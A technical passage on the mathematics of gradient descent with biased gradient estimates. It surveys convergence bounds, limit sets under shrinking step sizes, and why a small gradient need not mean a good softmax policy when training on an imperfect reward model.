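Suppose the loss h(x) is a bowl with straight sides, whose slope is never larger than 1, and the gradient estimate has a constant bias of −2. The average estimate is then h′(x) − 2, which is at most −1 everywhere, so each step moves x to the right by at least the step size α on average. Once x has passed 1, the loss rises by an average of α per step indefinitely. Without the bias, gradient descent would settle at 0.

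The trouble starts when the bias is as large as the steepest slope. Let the bias be −c with c > 0. The run can stop only where h′(x) = c:

- If c < 1, this happens at x = c, and the excess loss is c²/2.
- If c = 1, the bias cancels the slope at every x ≥ 1. A run that starts to the left of 1 approaches 1, and one that starts further right never moves.
- If c > 1, there is no stopping point and x goes to infinity.

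So the error settles at 0.49 when the bias is 0.99 but grows without limit when the bias is 1.01. This growth would be hard to spot, because x drifts by only 0.01α per step, or one unit every 10,000 steps when α = 0.01.

The theorem about gradients still holds in this example because its guarantee is so weak here. For c = 2, the floor on the squared gradient is 4, while the squared gradient itself never exceeds 1. The PL condition fails because the slope stays at 1 while the excess loss keeps growing. On the interval from −100 to 100, the condition holds with μ = 1/199, but no single positive μ works for the whole line.

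Some biases have a structure that prevents this. Gaussian smoothing estimates a gradient from the loss at two nearby points. Ajalloeian and Stich note that it still gets close to the optimum on convex losses like h, where a method with a general bias of the same size might not. Its average estimate is the exact gradient of a slightly blurred copy of f, so it minimizes a function close to f.

The Huber bias is also the gradient of a function, −2x, but that function has no lower bound. A bounded reward error is closer to the smoothing case, since E[Δ] can't exceed the largest error. But it doesn't keep the parameters bounded. In the earlier two-output example, the policy's logit went to minus infinity.

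### Other ways to bound the bias

Ajalloeian and Stich's bound with m and ζ, known as the bias–noise decomposition, is one of many in the literature. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023) compare eight existing assumptions in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* and add a ninth, Biased ABC, which they prove is the weakest. The table lists five of the nine in simplified form.

| Assumption | Main condition on the gradient estimate g | Floor on ‖∇f‖² for small steps |
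|---|---|---|
| Contractive | E‖g − ∇f‖² ≤ a‖∇f‖², with a < 1 | None |
| Absolute | E‖g − ∇f‖² ≤ C | C |
| Bias–noise decomposition | ‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇f‖² + ζ², with m < 1 | ζ²/(1 − m) |
| First and second moment limits | ⟨∇f, E[g]⟩ ≥ q‖∇f‖² and ‖E[g]‖ ≤ u‖∇f‖ | None |
| Biased ABC | ⟨∇f, E[g]⟩ ≥ q‖∇f‖² − c | c/q |

The assumptions without a floor all require the average gradient estimate to be zero wherever the true gradient is zero. A reward model with a persistent bias toward long answers usually violates this requirement, so the rows with a constant are the relevant ones for learned rewards.

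Biased ABC puts a lower bound on the inner product between the average estimate and the true gradient, whereas Ajalloeian and Stich put an upper bound on the length of the bias. Bounding the inner product is often more sensible. Suppose a reward model triples every true reward. Then g averages 3∇f, the bias is 2∇f and m = 4, far outside the range that Ajalloeian and Stich allow. But the average estimate still points in the direction of the true gradient, and dividing the step size by three restores exact gradient descent. Biased ABC covers this case with q = 3 and c = 0.

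A condition on the inner product alone would not be enough, because the estimates could still be arbitrarily long. Biased ABC therefore comes with a second inequality,

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(f − f*) + B‖∇f‖² + C.

The term with A lets the estimates grow with the excess loss. Demidovich and colleagues need it for biased subsampling, where a run draws data points with unequal and perhaps unknown probabilities. None of the eight older assumptions covers that estimator. The term also introduces a factor of (1 + LAα²)^T into their bound on the gradient, and this factor becomes very large in a long run unless the step size is small enough.

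To convert the older bound into the new one, write

⟨∇f, ∇f + b⟩ = ½(‖∇f‖² + ‖∇f + b‖² − ‖b‖²) ≥ ½(1 − m)‖∇f‖² − ½ζ².

So q = (1 − m)/2 and c = ζ²/2, and c/q is again ζ²/(1 − m). Under the PL condition, Demidovich and colleagues obtain a loss floor of c/(μq), twice the floor from the descent lemma. The more general assumption admits more kinds of bias, but a constant bias still produces a floor.

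### Adaptive step sizes

Language-model developers usually use adaptive methods such as Adam, which give each parameter its own step size, instead of plain SGD. AdaGrad divides a parameter's step by the root of the average of its past squared gradients. RMSProp does the same but gives recent gradients more weight. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, also averages the gradients themselves and never lets the divisor shrink.

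Such rescaling probably does not remove the floor. It multiplies the average estimate ∇f + b by a diagonal matrix A with positive diagonal entries. The product A(∇f + b) is zero only if ∇f = −b, so a run without noise has the same possible stopping points as one without rescaling.

The theorems agree. Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, prove that for AdaGrad and RMSProp with bounded gradients, the expected squared gradient after n steps, at a randomly chosen point of the run, is of order

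log n/√n + b_n,

where b_n depends on the bias. If the bias shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), the rate is the same as without bias. If the bias is constant, so is b_n. In the conference version of the work, Surendran and colleagues extend the result to AMSGrad and to SGD with momentum.

An experiment used AdaGrad on a least-squares problem with ten parameters, with noise and a bias added to every gradient. The effect of a constant bias of 1 never went away. Biases that faded faster did less harm, until at a rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the step number, AdaGrad converged as fast as it did with no bias.

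The guaranteed floor can be higher for adaptive methods such as AdaGrad than for plain SGD. For convex losses that meet the PL condition, Surendran and colleagues give a bound in which a constant bias of size ζ contributes Lρ²ζ²/μ² to the excess loss, where ρ is the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the method rescales the gradient. AdaGrad adds a small constant δ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, and ρ² can be as large as (G² + δ)/δ if no gradient estimate is longer than G. With G = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, ρ² is about 10⁸, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The method still stops at the same points as plain SGD, so the higher floor mostly reflects a loose proof.

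Still, rescaling can cause individual steps to raise the loss. Let the true gradient be (1, 1) and the bias (−1.3, 0). The bias is shorter than the gradient, and their sum (−0.3, 1) has a positive inner product with the true gradient, 0.7. If an adaptive method multiplies the first coordinate by 10, the sum becomes (−3, 1) and the inner product −2, so a small step now raises the loss. A relative bias with m < 1 is therefore safe for SGD but not automatically for AdaGrad. The conference version addresses this by placing the condition on the rescaled estimate.

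In experiments with image-generating models, Surendran and colleagues found that gradient bias had a fairly small effect on Adam, and they suggest that Adam's "bias correction" may help. That correction compensates for Adam's running averages starting at zero. It can't remove a constant gradient bias b, since the running average of a constant is that constant.

### Momentum

Momentum methods add a fraction of the previous step to the current one, which speeds up progress along flat directions. At a stopping point the previous step is zero, so the gradient estimate must also be zero. On the quadratic μx²/2 with a constant bias b, a convergent momentum method therefore ends at −b/μ, as gradient descent does.

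Gürbüzbalaban, Syed and Aybat (2025), in *Accelerated Gradient Methods with Biased Gradient Estimates*, study how strongly these methods amplify gradient errors. They use a quantity from control theory called the H∞ norm. For a run that starts at the optimum, it is the smallest number H such that

sum of excess losses ≤ H² × sum of squared gradient errors

for every sequence of errors with a finite sum of squares. On quadratic losses, H² is at least 1/(2μ) for every choice of step size and momentum, and gradient descent attains this value if α ≤ 2/(L + √(Lμ)).

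No tuning can push H² below 1/(2μ), which is the excess loss per unit of squared bias in the quadratic example. The definition of H² excludes a bias that lasts forever, because its sum of squares is infinite, but it includes one that lasts for a very long time and then stops. Along the flattest direction, the excess loss per step from such a bias approaches b²/(2μ) whatever the momentum.

Tuning for speed can raise H². In a test problem with μ = 1 and L = 3, the lowest possible H² is 0.5. Gradient descent with its fastest step size, 0.5, has H² = 1.5, and the formula of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues gives the same value for the fastest heavy-ball method, the classic form of momentum. For gradient descent, the error that produces this value lies along the steep direction and flips sign at every step. A constant bias still adds at most 0.5 per unit, so the faster settings are more sensitive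 to changing errors but no worse under a constant one.

For strongly convex losses that are not quadratic, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues bound the expected loss at the average of all the parameter settings visited during a run. Averaging is a standard way to reduce noise, but their bound keeps a constant term that covers noise and bias together, however long the run. The quadratic example shows that some such term is unavoidable, because if the parameters converge to −b/μ, their average does too.

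Momentum can remove other errors that look like bias. *Improved Convergence for Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Biased Gradients* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) considers machines that hold different data and exchange parameters only with their neighbors. In earlier methods, the differences between the local datasets added their own error floor. In the paper's method, each machine keeps a momentum average and a running estimate of the network's average momentum. If the gradient bias is purely absolute, the floor from the data differences disappears, leaving an error of order ζ². If the bias also has a relative part, the data differences contribute again, because one machine's gradient can be large even where the gradients across the network cancel.

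## The limit set when step sizes shrink to zero

With a fixed step size, noise keeps the parameters moving throughout training. Theorists often shrink the step size during the run so that the effect of the noise vanishes and only the effect of the bias remains. In the example with the 5 misrecorded as a 7, θ then converges to 4 instead of scattering around it.

The step sizes α_n must tend to zero, but their sum must grow without limit, or the run could stall partway. Setting α_n = 1/n meets both conditions. The floors for fixed step sizes bound averages, and they bound the loss only under the PL condition. With shrinking steps, one can prove where an individual run ends up, even if the loss has many minima.

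### The differential-equation method

The sum of the step sizes serves as elapsed time. With α_n = 1/n, a run reaches time 7.5 after a thousand steps and 14.4 after a million. Each unit of time contains more steps than the last, so more of the noise cancels. In the long run only the average movement matters, and without bias it follows the gradient flow dθ/dt = −∇f(θ).

We can therefore learn where a random sequence ends up by studying a differential equation. *A Class of Multi-particle Reinforced Interacting Random Walks* (2012) credits this method to Ljung and to Kushner and Clark.

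A persistent bias of size η does not cancel, so the run then follows a perturbed flow,

dθ/dt = −∇f(θ) − b(t), with ‖b(t)‖ ≤ η,

where b(t) can change direction at any moment.

### Chain-recurrent points

A limit point of a run is a setting that the run keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however long it continues. The run's limit set is the set of all its limit points. A run that converges has only one. To find which points could be limit points, we need to know which points a slightly perturbed flow can keep revisiting.

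A point θ is chain-recurrent if, however small δ > 0 is and however large t is, some route leads from θ back to θ by alternately following the flow for at least time t and jumping by at most δ. *Stochastic Approximation Beyond Gradient for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2023) calls these routes pseudo-orbits.

Every stationary point is chain-recurrent, because the flow leaves it where it is. A point on a slope normally isn't. For example, the gradient flow on f = x²/2 moves a point from x = 1 to about 0.37 after one unit of time, and jumps of 0.01 can never bring it back to 1. If a flow rotates around a circle, however, every point on the circle is chain-recurrent.

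Benaïm proved that, without bias, all limit points are chain-recurrent. For a gradient flow, this usually means that they are stationary. Tadić and Doucet note that the sets of chain-recurrent and stationary points coincide if f has at least as many continuous derivatives as it has parameters. If f is less smooth, the two sets can differ, because f can take different values on a connected set of stationary points. A perturbed run can then flow downhill and climb back along that set in tiny jumps.

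### Three bounds on the limit set

The main theorem of Tadić and Doucet bounds how far a persistent bias can move the limit set. It assumes shrinking steps, noise that averages out, and a run that stays in some compact (closed and bounded) region Q from some step onwards. The bias can be random and depend on the run's whole history. The following bounds then hold in the long run with probability 1. Here d is the number of parameters, and a critical value is the value of f at a stationary point.

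| Smoothness of f | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| The gradient is locally Lipschitz | The distance to the chain-recurrent set is at most ψ(η), a function that tends to 0 with η |
| f has p derivatives, with p > d | ‖∇f‖ ≤ Kη^(q/2), and f varies by at most Kη^q, where q = (p − d)/(p − 1) |
| f is real-analytic | ‖∇f‖ ≤ Lη^(1/2); the gap between f and the nearest critical value is at most Lη; the distance to the nearest stationary point is at most Lη^r, with r < 1 |

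The second row is of little use for large models. If f has a billion parameters and can be differentiated a billion and one times, then q is one billionth, and η^q is practically 1 for any realistic bias.

The third row applies to many common networks. A function is real-analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point, as softmax and common activation functions such as GELU and SiLU do. If answers have a maximum length, V_G is a finite sum of answer probabilities times fixed rewards, so for networks built from these functions it is analytic in the parameters even if the reward jumps between 0 and 1. The ReLU activation has a kink, so networks that use it fall outside the second and third rows. *Stochastic Approximation with Discontinuous Dynamics, Differential Inclusions, and Applications* (2021) proves a bound like the one in the first row for systems whose average update can jump.

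The proof depends on how a bias can make the loss rise. Under the perturbed flow, f changes at the rate

df/dt = −‖∇f‖² − ⟨∇f, b⟩ ≤ −‖∇f‖(‖∇f‖ − η).

A bias of size η can raise the loss f only where the gradient is smaller than η. To climb from one value to another, f must pass through every value in between at such a nearly stationary point. A theorem by Yomdin shows that the values of f at these points cover a total length of at most order η^q. So f cannot keep oscillating over a wider range, because it would have to rise through some value at which the gradient exceeds η everywhere.

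The bound on how much f varies also bounds the gradient. At a point where the gradient has size φ, well above η, f soon falls along the run by an amount of order φ², because the gradient can't vanish abruptly. For the run to return to that point, f has to rise by the same amount. Since f varies by at most order η^q, φ² is also at most of that order.

An analytic function has only finitely many critical values in Q. Each critical value has a band around it of width of order η, and the run's loss ends up inside these bands. If η is small enough that the bands do not overlap, the loss stays near a single critical value.

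The constants K and L depend on f and Q but not on η, and nobody can compute them for a neural network. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales with the bias but can't give the size of the error in a particular training run.

Tadić and Doucet apply the theorem to the policy-gradient estimator that discounts past actions by λ. The policy moves among finitely many states indefinitely, each step incurs a cost, and the aim is to lower the long-run average cost. The states must form an irreducible and aperiodic chain under every parameter setting, which means that the policy can reach every state from every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. If the action probabilities are analytic, the three bounds in the last row hold with 1 − λ in place of η. Moving λ from 0.9 to 0.99 then lowers the bound on the cost gap by a factor of 10, the bound on the gradient by a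 factor of 3.2, and, if r = ⅓, the bound on the distance by a factor of 2.2.

According to Tadić and Doucet, no earlier result guaranteed that this algorithm's limit approaches the stationary points as λ tends to 1. The strongest earlier result covered only a subsequence of the iterates.

### Flat minima and the exponent r

The exponent r measures how flat the loss is near its stationary points. For example, f(x) = x⁴/4 has gradient x³. With a bias of −0.001 added to that gradient, the run stops where x³ = 0.001, at x = 0.1. On the quadratic x²/2, the same bias would move the limit by only 0.001.

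A constant bias of size η moves the limit on the quartic by η^(1/3), so r = ⅓. Bringing the limit ten times closer to the optimum therefore requires a bias a thousand times smaller. But the bias has little effect on the loss. A bias of 0.001 moves the limit to x = 0.1, where the loss is only 0.000025 above the minimum.

A run also approaches the new limit very slowly. From x = 0, the biased flow takes about 100 units of time to cover four fifths of the distance. That is about 2,500 steps with α_n = 1/√n, but about 10⁴³ steps with α_n = 1/n. After a trillion steps with α_n = 1/n, x has reached only 0.028. For flat directions, the limit set can therefore be a poor description of where real training stops.

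How small can r get with many parameters? The bound on the distance comes from an inequality that Łojasiewicz proved for analytic functions,

distance to the nearest stationary point ≤ M‖∇f‖^s.

The theorem limits the gradient to order η^(1/2), which gives r = s/2. If the run converges to a single point, the gradient there is at most η, and r improves to s, as in the quartic example.

The exponent s can shrink exponentially with the number of parameters. Kollár, in *An Effective Łojasiewicz Inequality for Real Polynomials*, gives a family of examples. With ten variables, one of them is

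F = x₁⁴ + (x₁ − x₂²)² + (x₂ − x₃²)² + … + (x₉ − x₁₀²)².

This is only a fourth-degree polynomial, and its single minimum is 0, at the origin. But along the curve where every squared bracket is zero, F equals x₁₀²⁰⁴⁸. The gradient is correspondingly small, so s is 1/2,047. A bias of one in a million along x₁₀ moves the minimum from x₁₀ = 0 to about 0.99, while F rises by less than a billionth.

General guarantees are far weaker still. Basu and Mohammad-Nezhad (2022), in *Improved effective Łojasiewicz inequality and applications*, bound a point's distance to the solutions of a system of polynomial equations by a power s of the amount by which the point violates them. For the equations ∇f = 0, if they have degree at most k in n variables and finitely many solutions, 1/s is at most (8k)^(2(n+7)). For a fourth-degree loss with ten variables, k = 3, and the guaranteed s is about 10⁻⁴⁷. With infinitely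 many solutions, the exponent in the bound on 1/s grows with n² instead of n. They also show that the constant M cannot be bounded in terms of degree and dimension alone.

A language model has billions of parameters and its loss isn't a polynomial, so these results give no usable value of r. They also don't prove that r is tiny in practice. Kollár's polynomial is an extreme case, and in every example with a large exponent that Kollár knows of, the function is this flat in only one direction. But without knowing more about the loss, we can't conclude from a small bias that the parameters end up near those that unbiased training would find.

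The bound on the loss gap is of order η in any dimension, because its exponent does not depend on flatness. This bound is also more relevant for judging a policy, since users care about the policy's answers rather than its parameters.

### Two wells

The theorem bounds the distance to the nearest stationary point, which may be a bad one. The loss

f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 − 0.1x

has a good minimum at x = 1.05 and a worse one at −0.95, where the loss is 0.2 higher. Between them is a maximum near −0.10.

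Adding a constant bias b > 0 to the gradient pushes x to the left. The run stops where x³ − x − 0.1 + b = 0. For x > 0, x³ − x is never lower than −0.385, so this equation has a positive solution only if b is at most about 0.485. Above that value, the good well has no stopping point. The table shows where a run ends if it starts at the good minimum.

| Bias b | Final x | True loss above the minimum | Distance to nearest stationary point of f |
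|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 0.49 | −1.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

When b rises from 0.48 to 0.49, the limit jumps to the other well. The true loss nearly doubles, but the distance to the nearest stationary point halves, because the run now ends close to the worse minimum. The final gradient does not indicate the jump, since it equals the bias in both cases.

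The run with b = 0.49 also looks as if it has converged long before it has. Near x = 0.58, the bias and the slope almost cancel, so the flow takes more than 30 units of time to pass through this region. At a step size of 0.01, x moves very slowly for more than 3,000 steps before it drops into the other well.

A smaller bias can be harmless only because gradient descent is a local method. For any b above 0.1, the biased objective f(x) + bx is lowest in the left well. With b = 0.2, gradient descent from the right ends at 0.95 and loses 0.01, while finding the global minimum of the biased objective, at −1.05, would lose 0.21. Similarly, a policy that starts near good behavior may stay there even though worse behavior elsewhere has a higher learned reward. In that case, a search method that explores more widely would get a higher learned reward and a lower true reward.

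### A ring-shaped valley

A run can also satisfy all the bounds without ever settling down. Take two parameters and the loss

f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)²/4,

whose minima form a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Add the bias b = c(x₂, −x₁), which has length c on the ring and points along it. On the ring the true gradient is zero, so the parameters travel around it at speed c for ever, and every point on it is a limit point. The loss, the gradient and the distance to the stationary points are as good as without bias.

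With c = 0.01, a lap takes about 628 units of time. If α_n = 1/√n, the first lap ends after about 99,000 steps and the second after about 395,000 steps in total. Each lap takes more steps than the one before, but the laps continue indefinitely.

The motion does harm once some points on the ring are better than others. If we add a tilt of 0.009x₁ to the loss, the bias is still strong enough to push the parameters over the highest point, and the loss rises and falls by about 0.018 on every lap. If the tilt is steeper than the bias, for example 0.011x₁, the parameters stop partway up the slope.

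A fixed reward error cannot make the flow cycle, because its gradient bias is itself the gradient of a function and V_P never falls along the flow. The loss −V_P is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it falls along every path of the flow until the path stops. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* points out that stochastic approximation without a Lyapunov function can and does follow limit cycles. A biased critic, or a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's latest answers, could lead to such cycles.

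A fixed reward error can determine where on the ring training ends. If the bias is (0.000001, 0) everywhere, the parameters slide along the valley and stop almost exactly at (−1, 0), from almost any starting point. The true loss hardly changes. But when the designers are indifferent between many policies, even a tiny reward error can determine which one training produces, given enough time.

### Runs that stay bounded

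All these bounds apply only to runs that remain in a bounded region, and shrinking step sizes don't guarantee that. On x⁴/4, gradient flow from x = 5 converges to 0, but gradient descent with step sizes 0.1/n goes from 5 to −7.5, 13.6, −70 and about 8,600, and then diverges. Softmax policies can also leave every bounded region, even when training succeeds, because their logits can go to infinity.

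Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026), in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, approach persistent bias through input-to-state stability, an idea from control theory. Place the desired equilibrium at 0 and let ε be the largest bias. The perturbed flow is input-to-state stable if

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(ε)

for every bias of at most that size. The function β describes the influence of the starting point, which fades over time, and γ describes the lasting effect of the bias, which shrinks to zero with ε. On the quadratic μx²/2, for example, β is e^(−μt)|x(0)| and γ is ε/μ. The two-well loss fails the condition, because a run that starts in the wrong well stays there even without bias.

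The first theorem of Paul and colleagues assumes that the flow is input-to-state stable and that the iterates stay bounded with probability 1. For any target distance, it guarantees that the run ends up within that distance of the equilibrium if the bias is small enough. The proof compares the run with the perturbed flow over a long window. The fading influence of the starting point, the bias, and the remaining discretization error and noise combined each contribute at most a third of the target distance.

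A second theorem shows that the iterates stay bounded if the average update is globally Lipschitz and there is a Lyapunov function that grows like the squared distance from the equilibrium. The Lipschitz condition excludes the quartic. The proof also requires the bias to be small enough.

For gradient descent, Paul and colleagues assume the PL condition and a unique minimizer. They also assume that the excess loss lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance to that minimizer. These assumptions exclude the quartic, the two wells and the ring, but they allow a stronger conclusion than Tadić and Doucet's, that the run ends near the minimizer and not just near some stationary point.

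Their simulations show what can happen outside these assumptions. They estimate gradients from noisy function values at two points, one on each side of the current parameters. The bias bound has the form b₁/h + b₂h, where h sets the distance to the two points, so no choice of h makes the bound zero. On a loss with a single minimum, the final error after 100,000 steps was 0.020 for h = 0.1 and 0.032 for h = 1. For h = 0.0005 it was 73, because dividing by such a small distance amplifies the noise.

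On a loss with two equally good wells, the error was below 0.01 for the two moderate values of h and 0.25 for h = 1. The ridge between the wells is exactly 0.25 above their floor, so that run probably ended on top of it. Averaging the loss over such a wide range merges the two wells into one, with its minimum at the ridge. The top of the ridge is a stationary point of the true loss, so a bound on the distance to stationary points would not reveal the failure.

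Jiang and Xiao (2026), in *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods*, prove a similar result for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales whole matrices of parameters. They assume that the ideal update always points towards a target, with a strength of at least μ times the distance to it. If the actual average update differs from the ideal one by at most ε̄ in the long run, the parameters end up within ε̄/μ of the target. Because both optimizers take steps of limited length, the assumption can hold everywhere only with weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at every step.

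For these optimizers, noise can cause a persistent bias of its own. With a single parameter, the idealized version of Muon uses only the sign of the gradient estimate. Suppose the data points are 1, 1 and 7, and each step uses the sign of the slope at a randomly chosen point. The sampled slopes are unbiased, and they average to zero at the mean, θ = 3. But at any θ between 1 and 7, two of the three points give a sign that moves θ left, so the run ends at 1 even as the steps shrink. Jiang and Xiao's bound on ε̄ for Muon therefore has one term for the bias of the gradient estimate and another for its noise. Averaging many samples before taking the sign would reduce the noise term.

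*Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) avoids global assumptions of this kind. It studies the design of controllers for linear systems and shows that, with high probability, the iterates never leave a region where the loss is below a certain level. The conditions on the loss and the gradient estimates therefore need to hold only inside that region. But the bias in that setting shrinks with more data, unlike the bias of a frozen reward model.

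If nothing else keeps the parameters bounded, one can project them back into a fixed region whenever they leave it, as Paul and colleagues suggest, but the result can still be poor. With the Huber loss from earlier, a bias of −2 drives x to infinity. If we confine x to the interval from −100 to 100, the run stops at 100, where the true loss is 99.5 above its minimum and still slopes down towards the optimum.

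## Why a small gradient does not mean a good policy

Most theorems on biased gradient descent bound the gradient and rely on the PL condition, or a similar one, to show that the loss is nearly optimal. Softmax policies do not satisfy the PL condition. As a policy's probability on one answer approaches 1, its gradient shrinks to zero, even if the answer is bad.

### Gradients vanish near every certain policy

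The policy gradient of a tabular policy has one entry per output,

∂V/∂θ_y = π(y)(r(y) − V).

The factor r(y) − V is the advantage of y, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the policy gives some output z a probability of 1 − q, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Then V differs from r(z) by at most qR, so the entry for z is at most qR in size. The other outputs have a total probability of q, so their entries also add up to at most qR. Therefore

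‖∇V‖ ≤ √2 qR.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that picks output z 99.9% of the time has a gradient norm of at most 0.0014, whether z is the best output or the worst. Softmax gives every output some probability, so unless all rewards are equal, the gradient is never zero at finite logits, and the policy can approach a stationary point only as logits go to infinity.

### Settling on the worse of two outputs

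Let output A have a true reward of 1 and output B a true reward of 0.9. The reward model scores A correctly but overrates B by 0.2, so B's proxy reward is 1.1. With a logit θ for A and B's logit fixed at zero,

∇V_G = 0.1π(A)π(B),  b = −0.2π(A)π(B),  ∇V_P = −0.1π(A)π(B).

Training follows ∇V_P and moves towards B. The table shows gradient flow from an even start.

| Probability of B | Time | True gradient | Gradient bias | Regret |
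|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.025 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 133 | 0.009 | −0.018 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 1,082 | 0.00099 | −0.00198 | 0.099 |
| 99.9% | 10,128 | 0.0001 | −0.0002 | 0.0999 |

The true gradient and the bias both go to zero, while the regret rises to 0.1. Throughout the run, the bias is twice as large as the true gradient and points in the opposite direction. If the reward model had scored B correctly, the run would have ended at A, and its gradient would have been the same size at every moment, so an engineer who watches only the gradient norm can't tell the two runs apart.

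The general theorems give no useful guarantee here. The relative bias is m = 4, and Ajalloeian and Stich require m < 1. If we treat the bias as absolute instead, with ζ = 0.05, the floor on the squared gradient is 0.0025, four times its maximum value. Tadić and Doucet's theorem does not apply either, because θ goes to minus infinity.

θ diverges slowly, roughly as −log(t/10). It is about −6.9 after 10,000 units of time and about −9.2 after 100,000, so the divergence looks like a plateau. A KL penalty would keep the logits bounded, but it would also move the optimum.

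### A bound that depends on the best output's probability

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a weaker substitute for the PL condition. If y* is the best output of a tabular policy, then

regret ≤ ‖∇V_G‖ / π(y*).

The bound holds because the gradient's entry for y* is π(y*) times the regret, and a vector is at least as long as any of its entries. In the example with A and B, the two sides of the bound are equal. When B has probability 99.9%, the gradient is about 0.0001 and π(A) is 0.001, so the bound is about 0.1.

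Suppose a noiseless run stops where the true gradient has size 0.001. If the best output has a probability of 50%, the regret is at most 0.002. At 1% the bound is 0.1, and at 0.1% it is 1, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since regret can't exceed 1 anyway. When k outputs are equally good, their total probability divided by √k replaces the probability of the single best output. The bound therefore remains weak if a language model can phrase the best answer in a vast number of ways.

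*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) puts such inequalities in a general form,

‖∇f‖ ≥ C(θ)|f* − f|^(1−ξ).

The PL condition has a constant C and ξ = ½, while the inequality of Mei and colleagues has C = π(y*) and ξ = 0.

The factor π(y*) in the lower bound on the gradient's length cannot be replaced with a constant. Mei and colleagues show this with three outputs whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4 and whose probabilities are 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. The regret is 1 − 2ε, but the gradient's length is at most 3ε. With ε = 0.001, the regret is 0.998 and the gradient's length is 0.0024.

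The inequality also determines how fast training on the true reward works. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, each step with the exact gradient raises V_G by at least ‖∇V_G‖²/5. If c is the lowest probability that y* has during the run, this is at least c²/5 times the squared regret, and it follows that

regret after T steps ≤ 5/(c²T).

Under the PL condition, each step would remove a fixed fraction of the regret. With softmax policy gradient, progress slows as the regret shrinks, and Mei and colleagues prove that the plain version of the method can't converge faster than 1/T.

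The constant c can be very small. In the paper's example with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that starts with probabilities 5%, 1% and 94% is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are 1% and 5% instead, the policy moves to the second output and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. The reward is correct and the gradients are exact in both runs.

With the true reward, a tabular policy always converges to y*, so c is positive. But if the reward model prefers another output, π(y*) and c both go to zero. The inequality still holds at every moment, but in the limit the bound it gives becomes zero divided by zero.

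Entropy regularization rewards the policy for spreading its probability, which keeps every probability above a positive constant. Mei and colleagues show that ξ then rises to ½ and the regularized objective converges exponentially fast. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) considers alternatives to softmax with matching regularizers and proves an inequality whose coefficient depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues note that entropy regularization often doesn't noticeably improve language models because their output space is so large.

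### Low reward variance

The policy in the example with rewards 5, 4 and 4 is far from deterministic, since it splits its probability almost evenly between two outputs. Its gradient is small because nearly everything it produces earns the same reward. This case matters more for language models because, as Razin and colleagues point out, they rarely produce near-deterministic distributions.

The size of the policy gradient is limited by the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. The gradient's norm is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square score norm, by the same argument that bounded the gradient bias by the standard deviation of the reward error. In the example, with ε = 0.001, the reward variance is only about 0.002.

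A small gradient at the start would not matter much if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't, because low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small. For policies that produce text token by token, the time until the expected reward rises by a given amount is at least of order

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

The bound depends on the variance of the reward used in training, but it limits how fast both V_P and V_G can rise. A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor training signal if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if that model scores one good answer much higher than the rest. They also construct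 pairs of reward models in which each model works better than the other for some initial policies.

The main experiment used RLOO, a policy-gradient method, to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. ArmoRM, a strong reward model, served as the true reward. Five of the proxies were ordinary reward models, which ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but with smaller differences in reward. After normalization to a common scale, its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others.

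The perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across all the rewards in the experiment, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch (a pass through the prompts). Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, but that figure depends heavily on including the artificial sixth model. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

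For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. A reward error can therefore speed up training and still worsen the final result.

High variance is not sufficient either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every initial policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. Because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest rise in true reward.

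### Saddle points

When outputs share parameters, as in a neural network, the gradient can also vanish at a saddle point, from which V still rises in some direction. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show that policy gradient can escape saddle points despite some bias. They prove that it reaches a point where

‖∇V‖ ≤ ε and the largest eigenvalue of ∇²V is at most √(χε),

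where χ is a Lipschitz constant of the second derivatives. The second condition means that V curves upward only slightly, if at all, in every direction. The number of steps is of order ε^(−6.5), up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires noise that pushes the parameters in the upward-curving directions, which one can ensure by adding random noise to every update.

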